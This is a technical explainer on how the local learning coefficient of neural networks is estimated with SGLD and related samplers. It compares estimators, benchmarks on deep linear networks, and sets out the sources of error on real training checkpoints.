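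The theorem requires β to shrink because the samples have to lie far enough above the minimum for the true rise in loss to outweigh the randomness of the data. Another reason to choose β₀ = 1 comes from the free energy F, which equals the average of E[nL_n(w)] over all β from 0 to 1. E[nL_n(w)] must therefore equal F at some β in between, and Watanabe proved that this β is close to 1/log n for large n.

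The theorem has several conditions, which matter for neural networks:

- The weights lie in a closed, bounded region, and the prior is positive at the best weights.
- The log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights. The kink in a ReLU unit violates this.
- All the best weight settings define the same distribution. For the log-likelihood ratio between the best weights and any others, the mean is at least some fixed positive multiple of the mean square. This always holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear for real data.
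- For a local estimate, no weights in the region have a lower population loss than w*, and none with an equal loss have a smaller λ.

### Hot samples

Setting β to 1/log n means sampling at a temperature of T = log n, which is about 10.8 for 50,000 examples. This gives the data the weight of only about 4,600 examples. Prediction studies often use a much lower temperature, T = 0.1 or below. The high temperature would make poor predictions, but learning coefficient estimation uses it to measure a volume.

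A higher temperature also makes it easier for a chain to leave the area around the trained network. At T = 10.8, the density at the top of the earlier 5-unit energy barrier is 63 per cent of its value at the bottom, compared with 0.7 per cent at T = 1. A local estimate therefore needs a way to keep the chain there.

### The SGLD procedure

Lau and colleagues adapted Watanabe's estimator to large networks as follows:

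1. Take the trained weights w* and compute their loss L_n(w*) on the full training set.
2. Start an SGLD chain at w*, with β = 1/log n and a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*.
3. At each step, draw a batch, record its loss, and change the weights by Δw = (δ/2) [ nβ g + γ(w* − w) ] + √δ · η. Here δ is the step size, g is the average gradient of the log-likelihood over the batch, and η is the usual Gaussian noise.
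4. Discard the burn-in and average the remaining batch losses.
5. Subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

Using the batch losses takes almost no extra compute, because the sampler already computes them to get the gradients. Researchers can also freeze most of the network and sample only the weights of one component, which gives an estimate for that component.

This chain starts at the bottom of the loss, so during burn-in its loss rises until it levels off, whereas the loss in a prediction run that starts from random weights begins high and falls. Stopping too early makes λ̂ too low, and Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward drift can mean a significant underestimate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they typically ran 3,000 steps with δ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, and kept only the last 10 per cent. In a flat direction, such a run moves a weight by only about 0.02, while the pull alone would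 allow about 1, so the short run keeps the chain local more than the pull does.

They consider the step size, δ, the most important setting. Steps that are too small stop the chain from reaching equilibrium, and steps that are too large inflate the estimate or make the chain diverge. To choose δ, they calculate the share of steps a Metropolis test would accept and aim for 90 to 95 per cent, but they don't reject any steps.

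The subtraction in step 5 requires precise loss estimates. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so an error of 0.001 in either average loss shifts λ̂ by 4.6. Hitchcock and Hoogland subtract the loss on the first batch instead of the loss on the full training set, which saves computation but adds noise to the baseline.

The procedure also departs from the theorem. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that a Gaussian pull doesn't confine the weights to a bounded region. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the coefficient with the pull equals the true λ for suitable values of γ. They also use trained weights, which minimise the training loss, where the theorem uses weights that minimise the population loss. Watanabe calls this replacement inappropriate for degenerate models, because the gap in total training loss between the two sets of weights can be much larger than in an ordinary model.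 The gap doesn't grow with n, so its effect on λ̂ shrinks, but only like 1/log n. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from the replacement in deep linear networks.

The procedure works to some extent even though SGLD covers a full posterior poorly. Murfet was initially very pessimistic, but now thinks that λ may depend on robust features of the posterior that are easy to extract. This is plausible because the estimator needs only the average loss, so a chain doesn't have to travel the whole length of a flat valley where the loss is the same everywhere. Murfet still trusts changes in λ̂ more than its absolute values, which are probably wrong for language models.

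### Other estimators

A different sampler can supply the same average. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) uses the No-U-Turn Sampler in place of SGLD. Other methods change the formula, mostly to avoid the baseline L_n(w*). Watanabe's paper includes one that samples at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂:

λ̂ = ( E₁[nL_n(w)] − E₂[nL_n(w)] ) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

The baseline is the same at both temperatures, so it cancels. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, lets the two temperatures approach each other, which turns the difference into a variance:

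λ̂ = β² Var[nL_n(w)]

This agrees with the gamma distribution above, whose variance is λ/(nβ)². It needs only one chain, and Imai proves that it converges to λ as n grows, with an error of order 1/√(log n).

The variance is more sensitive to noise and outliers than the mean. Noise in the batch losses largely cancels in their average but adds to their variance. If batch losses fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.02 for reasons unrelated to the weights, Imai's formula with 50,000 examples would add about 8,500 to λ̂. A user must therefore compute full-data losses or correct for the noise, as the title of *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) suggests. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) describes a run in which outliers pushed the variance estimate to 4.07 when the true λ was 1.25.

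Takio and Suzuki propose replacing the baseline with nT_n, the total training loss of the ordinary Bayesian average:

λ̂ = ( E[nL_n(w)] − nT_n ) / log n

The same outliers raised this estimate only to 1.59, because they affect a mean linearly and a variance quadratically. The tests used small statistical models. For a large network, the method would require samples at T = 1, which poses the same difficulties as sampling for prediction.

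### Bounds and exact values

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives limits on λ without any sampling. Its rank r is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards at the minimum. Each contributes 1/2, so λ is at least r/2. In the remaining d − r directions, the loss can't start with a cubic term, because it would then fall below the minimum on one side. It therefore rises no faster than a fourth power, and each of these directions contributes at most 1/4:

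r/2 ≤ λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4

In Watanabe's example with three weights, r = 1, so λ lies between 0.5 and 1. Its true value is 0.75. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) checks the lower bound at six points in small linear models with known λ. The bound held at all six, but at one point 2λ differed from the rank because of higher-order terms that the Hessian doesn't include.

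The limits are loose when most directions are flat. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 100,000, they are 50,000 and 275,000. In practice, many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are tiny but not exactly zero, so the rank also depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses.

Exact learning coefficients are known only for special models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any loss that is a polynomial in two weights with rational coefficients, and suggests using the results to calibrate sampling-based estimates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for three-layer networks with analytic units, but notes that general formulas remain largely unknown. Deep linear networks are the main large-scale models with known exact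 values, which come from a formula Aoyagi published in 2024.

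## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

Deep linear networks are the main test of sampling-based estimates, because their true learning coefficient λ is known even at the size of real networks. Such a network outputs Wx, where x is the input and W = W_N ⋯ W₁ is the product of its N weight matrices. In the tests, the loss is close to its minimum exactly when every entry of W is close to the matching entry of a target matrix B. Each entry of W is a polynomial in the weights, so finding λ is a problem in algebra.

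Symmetry reduces the problem to finitely many cases. If P is an invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂P⁻¹ doesn't change the product W. This is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it doesn't change λ either. Repeating such changes between all the layers, and at the input and output, can turn any solution into matrices of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. A given network has only finitely many solutions of this form.

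Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all solutions. If every layer has width d and B has rank r (the number of independent directions in its output), the formula reduces to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a remainder of at most N/16

For example, ten layers of width 1,000 have 10 million weights. If B has rank 500, λ is 443,750, whereas an ordinary model with as many weights would have a λ of 5 million.

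Other solutions for the same B can have a higher λ. For example, with two layers of width 2 and B equal to zero, λ is 1.5 if both matrices are zero. If W₁ is the identity and W₂ is zero, all four entries of W₂ must stay close to zero while W₁ can vary freely, so λ is 4/2 = 2. Lehalleur and Rimányi published geometric results in 2024 that make it possible to calculate λ at any solution, not just the most degenerate ones.

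### The first large tests

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tests the SGLD procedure on 545 random linear networks, in six size classes from about 1,000 to 100 million weights. Furman and Lau tuned the step size once per class and had to lower it from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest. Some chains still diverged. The remaining estimates were close to the theoretical values in every class, including when the chain started from weights that SGD had found. Lau and colleagues got the same result from the same kind of test, but Furman and Lau co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

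The main weakness is that Furman and Lau sampled around randomly chosen solutions but compared the estimates with Aoyagi's formula, which gives only a lower bound on λ there. In the small example above, an estimate of 1.5 at the second solution would match the formula exactly but be 25 per cent too low. In the ten-layer example, λ is 500,000 at any solution where nine of the ten matrices are invertible, so the formula's value can be 11 per cent too low. With a target of very low rank and many layers, it can be too low by almost half. Furman and Lau acknowledged the problem and expected the formula's value to be close to the true λ, but couldn't be certain.

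Their data also made the task easier. The labels were the exact outputs of the network under study, so every example had zero loss and zero gradient at the starting weights. Batch noise was therefore weak near those weights, and the baseline loss that the estimator subtracts was exactly zero.

In another test, they estimated λ while training linear networks. When the starting weights are very small, these networks learn the target one rank at a time, and the loss falls in steps. The estimates rose as the loss fell, as they should, because λ increases with rank. This supports using the estimates to detect changes during training, though the loss curve already showed the same changes in these networks.

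### A benchmark with exact values

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed the lower-bound problem by constructing solutions whose λ they could calculate exactly. For the most degenerate solutions, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw the number of layers, the width d and a rank r between 0 and d/2 at random.
2. Set every matrix to have r ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
3. Mix the entries with random changes of basis, which leave λ unchanged but make the matrices look more like ordinary weights.

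Aoyagi's formula is exact for these solutions. The tests also use "generic" solutions, in which each matrix gets its own random rank and its rows and columns are shuffled before the mixing. Generic solutions are usually less degenerate. Calculating their λ requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which becomes infeasible for large networks, so the generic tests stop at about 10,000 weights.

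| Solutions tested | Approximate size | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic and most degenerate | Up to 10,000 weights | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| Most degenerate | 100,000 weights | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| Most degenerate | 1 million weights | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| Most degenerate | 10 million weights | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| Most degenerate | 100 million weights | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

The training sets had a million examples, this time with noisy labels. Each chain took 50,000 steps with batches of 500, and only the last 10 per cent counted towards the estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain per network, preferring to spend their compute on more networks, and compared five samplers:

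- **SGLD**, in its plain form.
- **RMSPropSGLD**, which divides each weight's step size by the recent size of its gradients.
- **AdamSGLD**, which does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average.
- **SGHMC**, a small-batch relative of HMC that gives the weights momentum, with friction and noise.
- **SGNHT**, which is like SGHMC but raises the friction when the weights move too fast and lowers it when they move too slowly.

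For each sampler and step size, they recorded the relative error (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. They also recorded its spread across networks, the share of runs that failed numerically, and how often the estimates ranked two networks correctly.

### Accuracy and step size

In the 10-million-weight class, every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size. For plain SGLD, however, a significant share of the runs diverged at those step sizes. The average excludes those runs because they produced no usable estimate, so someone who needs an estimate for one particular network can't count on plain SGLD to provide it.

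RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better combined low average error with low spread. This is probably because they take shorter steps where the loss is steep, where plain SGLD tends to diverge. Their lead was similar at 1 million weights, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

They also ranked networks correctly over a wider range of step sizes in the larger classes. Good rankings appeared at smaller step sizes than accurate values did. This makes sense because a chain that stops too early can underestimate every λ by a similar fraction without changing the order. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider rankings more important than absolute values in many applications, such as tracking λ during training.

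But most pairs of networks in this test are easy to rank. In the 10-million-weight class, the true λ ranges from about 66,000 to 1.9 million. It lies between about 0.26d² and 0.47d², so the width alone gives the right order for most pairs. Two checkpoints of the same network have the same width, and their λ values may differ by only a few per cent. Ranking a high share of pairs correctly in this test is weak evidence that the estimates can rank networks whose λ values are that close.

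### Errors that depend on degeneracy

On the small networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested each sampler at both kinds of solution, using the step size that gave the best average accuracy. All five had more spread at the most degenerate solutions, and their average errors changed too:

| Sampler | Most degenerate solutions | Generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low | Accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD | Accurate or slightly too high | Consistently too high |
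| SGHMC and SGNHT | Similar accuracy to generic, more spread | Accurate |

Larger steps did not correct SGLD's underestimates and mostly caused more numerical failures. SGLD's sampling is a more likely cause than the estimator. The estimator could account for part of the shortfall, because the volume formula can contain a logarithm at these solutions, which makes the estimate too low even with a perfect sampler, as in the earlier example of w₁²w₂². But that error would affect all five samplers, and the two adaptive ones didn't underestimate.

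Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the adaptive samplers' overestimates at generic solutions. One possible cause is that their implementation omits the correction term for changing step sizes. They did not test whether including it would help.

These errors can distort comparisons as well as absolute values. Suppose training takes a network from a generic solution with λ = 100 to a more degenerate one with λ = 80, a fall of 20. If SGLD is accurate at the first and 10 per cent too low at the second, its estimate falls from 100 to 72, which overstates the change by 40 per cent. If an adaptive sampler is 10 per cent too high at the first and accurate at the second, its estimate falls from 110 to 80, which overstates the change by 50 per cent. The 10 per cent figure is illustrative, but the directions of the errors match those in the benchmark.

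Overall, SGHMC and SGNHT did best on the small networks, and the adaptive samplers did best on the large ones. The tests on large networks covered only the most degenerate solutions, so this benchmark doesn't show whether the adaptive samplers also overestimate at generic solutions in networks with millions of weights.

### Why a visible failure is useful

On a real network the true value is unknown, so the user needs some other sign that the step size is wrong. Above a certain step size, RMSPropSGLD's estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the upper limit on λ, where d is now the number of weights. The loss along the chain also spikes sharply, so the user can tell that the step size needs reducing. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually and its loss curve looks normal, so a user may accept a bad estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore count the sudden failure as an advantage of RMSPropSGLD.

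Checking that an estimate does not exceed d/2 catches only very large errors. In the ten-layer example, d/2 is 5 million and the true λ is 443,750, so an estimate ten times too high would still pass.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD with RMSPropSGLD on a small language model, a four-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. They estimated λ for individual heads at checkpoints throughout training and show the results for one head in the third layer, at four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD did, with fewer spikes in the loss. When its steps were too large, RMSPropSGLD returned no estimate, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate one.

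Nobody knows the true λ of an attention head, so this test measures consistency rather than accuracy. If RMSPropSGLD overestimates here as it does at generic solutions of linear networks, its curves could agree with each other and all be too high. The choice of step sizes may also have favored one sampler, because RMSPropSGLD divides the nominal step size by the size of the gradients, so the same four values produce different actual steps in the two samplers.

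### Checks on other models

The benchmark doesn't include a sampler with an accept-or-reject test. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with one, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (HMC with a single leapfrog step per iteration), on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two samplers' estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the larger ones. So using small batches and omitting the test had little effect on the estimates here. But the labels were again free of noise, which keeps batch noise low, and both samplers used the same step size. If the chains were too short to reach equilibrium, both would have underestimated λ.

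They also checked whether the estimate stays the same when ReLU units are rescaled, as the true λ does. It did, over eight orders of magnitude, but only after they had set each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling. Apart from the effect of the pull towards the starting weights, the chain in the rescaled network then makes the same moves as the original chain in different units, so the test was almost bound to succeed. On a real network, the sampler would have to learn suitable step sizes by itself.

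Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, used SGLD to estimate the learning coefficient of two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and r hidden units. The theoretical value is 100r − 0.5r², and the curve fitted to the estimates is 87.3r − 0.429r², ignoring any constant term. Lakkapragada calls this a clean match. The fitted curve has the right shape, but its values are about 12 per cent too low across most of the range.

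The estimates were also too low for polynomials, which should be an easy case. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients and no degeneracy, so λ is (k + 1)/2. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval creates degeneracy, because different coefficients could then give the same function. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A better explanation is that many coefficients hardly affect the output. Suppose that in some direction the data contribute an energy of kw²/2 to the sampled distribution, where k now stands for curvature, and the pull contributes γw²/2. The variance of w is then 1/(k + γ), and the direction adds

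½ · k/(k + γ)

to the estimate. This is close to ½ if k is much larger than γ, and close to zero if k is much smaller. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x⁵ has a k of about 0.014 with Lakkapragada's 500 examples and squared error as the loss. With γ = 1, it adds 0.007 instead of 0.5. The estimator thus treats a nearly flat direction as completely flat, although the two differ in the true λ.

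Modular addition provides a looser check on a nonlinear network, which receives two whole numbers below a prime p and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. In a 2023 hackathon experiment that inspired Lakkapragada's tests, the estimates for networks that had learned the rule grew almost exactly in proportion to p, as theory predicted. But they were close to 8p, twice the 4p given by an idealised calculation for one circuit (a group of weights that performs the addition). The experimenters suggested that the sampler was exploring solutions with two circuits, but every network had learned at least four circuits. For random tables, which a network can only memorise, the estimates grew roughly with p², in line with the number of entries, until p reached about 25. The experiment supports the way the estimates scale with the difficulty of the task, but it can't confirm their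 absolute size, because the predictions come from an idealised network and the experimenters explained the factor of two only after seeing the result.

### From linear to nonlinear networks

Linear networks have only a limited kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that λ in these networks is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In general, λ can be smaller than that. The loss w⁴, for example, has one such direction but a λ of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Nonlinear networks may have many directions like the one in w⁴, and a sampler could pass every test on linear networks without measuring these directions correctly.

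The benchmark also has few nearly flat directions like those that spoiled the polynomial estimates. To keep the computation stable, Hitchcock and Hoogland chose changes of basis that stretch or shrink any direction by a factor of at most 1.65. With a million examples, the data then constrain nearly every direction that isn't exactly flat far more tightly than the pull does. Real networks have many directions with small but nonzero curvature, so the estimate is likely to be below the true λ and will change with γ and the number of examples. Trained networks also rarely are exactly at a minimum, which causes further errors.

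Success on linear networks is still substantial evidence, because it shows that a short chain can recover a property of the local geometry in 100 million dimensions, where no convergence theorem guarantees it. A sampler that fails this test at a given size shouldn't be trusted on a nonlinear network of similar size. But passing the test doesn't provide an error bar for the nonlinear network. Lau and colleagues accept that they cannot calibrate their ResNet-18 estimates, and they compare them only between networks that differ in a single training setting. The sampler settings don't transfer either. Furman and Lau had to tune them separately for each model size, and even within one size class, a shared step size suited some networks much better than others.

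## What distorts the estimates on real networks during training?

A checkpoint from the middle of training usually has many nearly flat directions and is not at a minimum, unlike the linear networks in the benchmark. Both differences distort λ̂ by amounts that depend on the sampler's settings.

### Directions that are almost flat

In the polynomial example, a direction added ½ · k/(k + γ) to the estimate, where k was the curvature that the data gave the sampled distribution. If the loss itself has curvature h, then k = nβh, and the direction contributes

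½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of the true ½. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 10 contributes 0.498, but one with h = 0.01 contributes only 0.12. The contribution reaches half its full value at h = γ/(nβ), which is 0.033 here. So λ̂ roughly counts the directions whose curvature is above that threshold. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai derives a formula for all directions at once, which reduces to the sum of these terms when the gradient is zero.

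A weaker pull lowers the threshold but makes it easier for the chain to leave the neighbourhood. For chains that escape or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, and they warn that a much stronger pull can outweigh the data. Raising nβ also lowers the threshold, but it magnifies every error in the measured losses.

*The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (2026) demonstrates the threshold in an experiment. In theory, λ should differ between inputs on a flat surface and inputs on a surface with any curvature. The experiment varied the height of a bump on an otherwise flat surface. With a wide bump, the estimate rose smoothly and passed the flat surface's value at a height of about 0.1. With a narrow bump, which affects few inputs, the estimate stayed near the flat surface's value until the height reached 1.

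### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of λ requires the weights w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out. During training, the loss usually still slopes at w*. Cai works out the extreme case, in which the loss is exactly linear. Let x be the displacement from w*, g the gradient, t = nβ, and r = 1/√γ the radius that the pull allows. The sampling density is proportional to

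exp(−t g·x − |x|²/(2r²))

Completing the square shows that this is a Gaussian with standard deviation r in every direction, centred at x = −tr²g instead of at w*. The average loss is therefore lower than the loss at w* by tr²‖g‖², and multiplying by t gives

λ̂ = −t²r²‖g‖²

The loss also varies along the chain, with variance r²‖g‖². Imai's estimator multiplies this variance by t², so its estimate has the same magnitude but is positive. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and a gradient of length 0.1, the two estimates are −9 and +9. Neither is a learning coefficient, because the surface has no curvature and no minimum.

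In a real network, the slope usually leads down to a nearby basin. If the loss at w* is Δ above the loss at the bottom, and the chain settles around the bottom, the mean-loss estimate is too low by nβΔ. For Δ = 0.01, this error is 0.3 at nβ = 30 but 46 at nβ = 4,600. An estimate can therefore be positive and still badly wrong. As training brings the network closer to the bottom, Δ shrinks and λ̂ rises, which looks like an increase in complexity even if the shape of the basin never changes.

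Negative estimates are a visible sign of this problem. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* infers from a negative estimate that w* was not a minimum. This is often right, but Lau and colleagues point out that the estimate can also be negative when w* is a local minimum, if the chain moves to a region with lower loss. This happened in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a study of very small networks in which some chains dropped from one solution to a better one. Smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull towards w* can prevent such escapes. But the first two may leave the neighbourhood underexplored, and the third hides weakly curved directions, so an estimate that these changes make positive may still be inaccurate.

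Measuring only where training has levelled off reduces the slope problem. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find cheese in a small grid and took estimates at six checkpoints within each of three stretches of roughly constant performance. However, a plateau may be a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. The formula for a curved direction still applies if h is slightly negative. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a direction with h = −0.01 contributes −0.21. If nβh + γ is negative, the pull is too weak to keep the chain from sliding away.

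Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, acknowledge that their checkpoints may not be minima. They argue that the estimator is well defined at any weights and gives stable values after careful tuning, especially of γ. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, since a perfect sampler would return −9 every time on the linear loss above.

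### Noise from small batches

Imai's variance formula avoids the question of which loss to subtract, but batch noise inflates it. Cai removes this noise as follows:

1. Run the chain as usual.
2. At each retained point, compute the loss on N fresh batches, drawn independently of the batches that drive the chain.
3. Record the average of the N losses and their variance s².
4. Take the variance of the averages across all retained points, subtract the mean of s²/N, and multiply by (nβ)².

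The N losses at one point differ only because of the batches, so s²/N measures the noise that remains in their average. Cai proves that the result is an unbiased estimate of how much the true loss varied along that particular chain, scaled by (nβ)². The proof does not show that the chain sampled correctly.

The correction works on a loss of w², for which λ is 0.5. With nβ = 10,000, 64 evaluations per point and noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, it reduced the estimate from 6.83 to 0.58. Without noise, the chain's finite steps would give 0.55.

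Cai then trained five small networks on handwritten digits for 100 epochs and ran five chains from each checkpoint. These are the averages:

| Estimate | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, minus the checkpoint's own loss | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Mean loss, minus the lowest loss on the same chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean loss, minus the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
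| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected for noise | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

Batch noise made up 55.1 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5 per cent at epoch 40 and 59.2 per cent at epoch 100. Between epochs 40 and 100, the noise fell by 290 while the corrected estimate rose by 48, so the uncorrected estimate fell and hid the rise. All five networks showed this pattern.

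The first three rows use the same chains and average losses, and differ only in the baseline. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, one rises and the other two fall, so the choice of baseline alone can reverse a conclusion about training. The version that subtracts the checkpoint's own loss was negative until epoch 8, while the corrected variance was positive. These signs match what a linear loss would produce, but the sizes differed, so the loss was not simply linear.

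The late rise in the corrected estimate is not clearly a change in curvature either. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each chain, the average change between epochs 40 and 100 became negative. The size of the estimate also depended heavily on the radius r. At epoch 40, it was 65 at the smallest radius tested and 840 at a radius eight times larger. The late rise was more consistent, appearing in 19 of 20 combinations of network and radius.

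With the correction, each step in this experiment used 512 batches of 64 images, or 32,768 evaluations, for a training set of 60,000. Computing the exact loss on the whole training set at every second step would have taken less computation and left no batch noise to correct. The correction makes more sense for datasets too large to evaluate in full that often.

Batch noise affects the mean-loss estimate less. If batch losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, the mean of 300 of them has an error of about 0.001. This shifts λ̂ by about 5 at nβ = 4,600 and by 0.03 at nβ = 30. Taking the baseline from a single batch typically shifts λ̂ much more, by 92 and 0.6 at the same values of nβ.

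### Chains that stop too early

A chain that stops too early misses mainly the flatter directions. If it starts at a minimum and takes τ small steps of size ε, the contribution of a direction with curvature h is

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · (1 − e^(−ε(nβh + γ)τ))

Flat directions take longer than steep ones to reach their full contribution. Carroll and colleagues used nβ = 30, γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, and ran chains of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500. With these settings, a direction with h = 0.01 should eventually contribute 0.48, but after 4,000 steps it contributes only 0.03.

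This shortfall can be almost invisible in a plot of the loss. Suppose a network has 100 directions with h = 10 and another 100 with h = 0.01, and is otherwise flat. The equilibrium value of λ̂ is 98. At these settings, λ̂ is 51.8 when the burn-in ends and 52.9 when the chain stops, a drift of only 2 per cent, so most users would accept the estimate. A long burn-in helps only if it is long enough for the slow directions to equilibrate, which here would take hundreds of thousands of steps.

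### How researchers choose the settings

Tuning the sampler can be costly when the true value is unknown, as *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* notes. Researchers therefore look for settings at which the estimate stops changing. Carroll and colleagues, whose transformers had 2.65 million weights, proceeded as follows:

1. Pick a few training runs and checkpoints, and estimate λ for each over a grid of values of ε and nβ.
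2. Plot λ̂ against ε for each nβ, and look for a plateau, where λ̂ no longer depends on ε. The bend where the curve levels off is the "elbow".
3. Among the settings on a plateau, choose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to the theoretical n/log n.
4. Then choose the largest ε, which keeps the chains short.

This led to nβ = 30. The theory prescribes n/log n, which is about 8 million for the 153.6 million sequences used in training, so the sampler ran at a far higher temperature than prescribed.

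A plateau is better evidence than a flat loss trace, because increasing ε tenfold has nearly the same effect on slow directions as running the chain ten times longer. In the example with 200 curved directions, the tenfold increase would raise λ̂ from 53 to more than 70 and expose the problem. But some degenerate losses may have no clear plateau. For the loss w₁²w₂², Cai increased the step size a thousandfold, and the mean-loss estimate rose from 0.30 to 0.57. The correct value at those settings was 0.43.

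Carroll and colleagues also checked their chains for drift with the Geweke test, which compares the start of a chain's retained part with its second half. The test suggested that most chains were far from converged. The researchers set this result aside because the differences were small in practice, below 1 per cent for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2 per cent for 22. But as the example shows, a drift this small can come from many slow directions that have barely begun to contribute, so the chains may have been far from converged after all.

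*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) recommends plotting the running value of λ̂ for each chain. The plots show when estimates explode because the gradient term is too large, when they have not levelled off, and when chains escape to better solutions because the pull is too weak. Gross failures show up clearly, but a slow drift is easy to miss.

Published settings vary widely. In a flat direction, a chain gets roughly as far as the smaller of √(ετ), the distance it would wander without a pull, and 1/√γ, the limit set by the pull alone. The table assumes all three groups used the same form of the update rule.

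| Study and network | γ | ε | Steps | √(ετ) | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Carroll and colleagues, transformers | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Lakkapragada, modular addition | 5 | 0.003 | 500 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Lakkapragada, linear networks | 1 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Lakkapragada, autoencoders | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 2,000 | 0.14 | 1 |

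The length of the chain limited Carroll and colleagues' measurement, as it did for Lau and colleagues' ResNet-18, and γ hardly mattered. In Lakkapragada's modular addition networks, the pull set by γ was a tighter limit than the chain's length. Estimates from different rows measure neighbourhoods of different sizes, so their absolute values aren't comparable.

Users can copy sampler settings from software examples without repeating the tuning behind them. The documentation of one widely used package, *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*, warns that all sampling is sensitive to the settings and links to a guide. The example in the documentation uses nβ = 30, a step size of 0.001 and four chains of 200 draws.

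### Fixed or retuned settings

A researcher who follows one network through training must also decide whether to keep the sampler settings fixed. Carroll and colleagues kept them fixed to make comparisons fair, and accepted that some checkpoints had not converged. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* used one setting along whole training runs, because nobody could predict which solutions a run would visit, and this produced the negative estimates. For a table of known solutions, it instead used a step size chosen by hand for each group of solutions with similar loss, so that most chains stayed where they started.

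Retuning between checkpoints can change λ̂ even if the network stays the same. For example, if a researcher halves ε at one checkpoint but keeps the number of steps, the slow directions contribute about half as much, and λ̂ falls. Doubling the number of steps avoids this. Lau and colleagues also advise running a longer chain after lowering the step size, so that the loss levels off again. Changing nβ or γ between checkpoints is harder to justify, because it alters which directions contribute to λ̂ even with a perfect sampler.

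Settings can also change during training without anyone retuning them. Cai sets the radius r from the typical size of the weights at each checkpoint, so the pull weakens as the weights grow. A fixed γ has the opposite problem, because the radius stays the same and so shrinks relative to the growing weights.

### A useful number that is not λ

These errors matter less if λ̂ is useful in its own right. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) makes this case for language models. It breaks the patterns in the training text into components called modes, and argues that estimates at a given inverse temperature β cannot be used to distinguish the full loss from a simplified loss that leaves out the weaker modes. Raising β brings finer patterns into the estimate, so on this view nβ sets the resolution of the measurement and has no single correct value.

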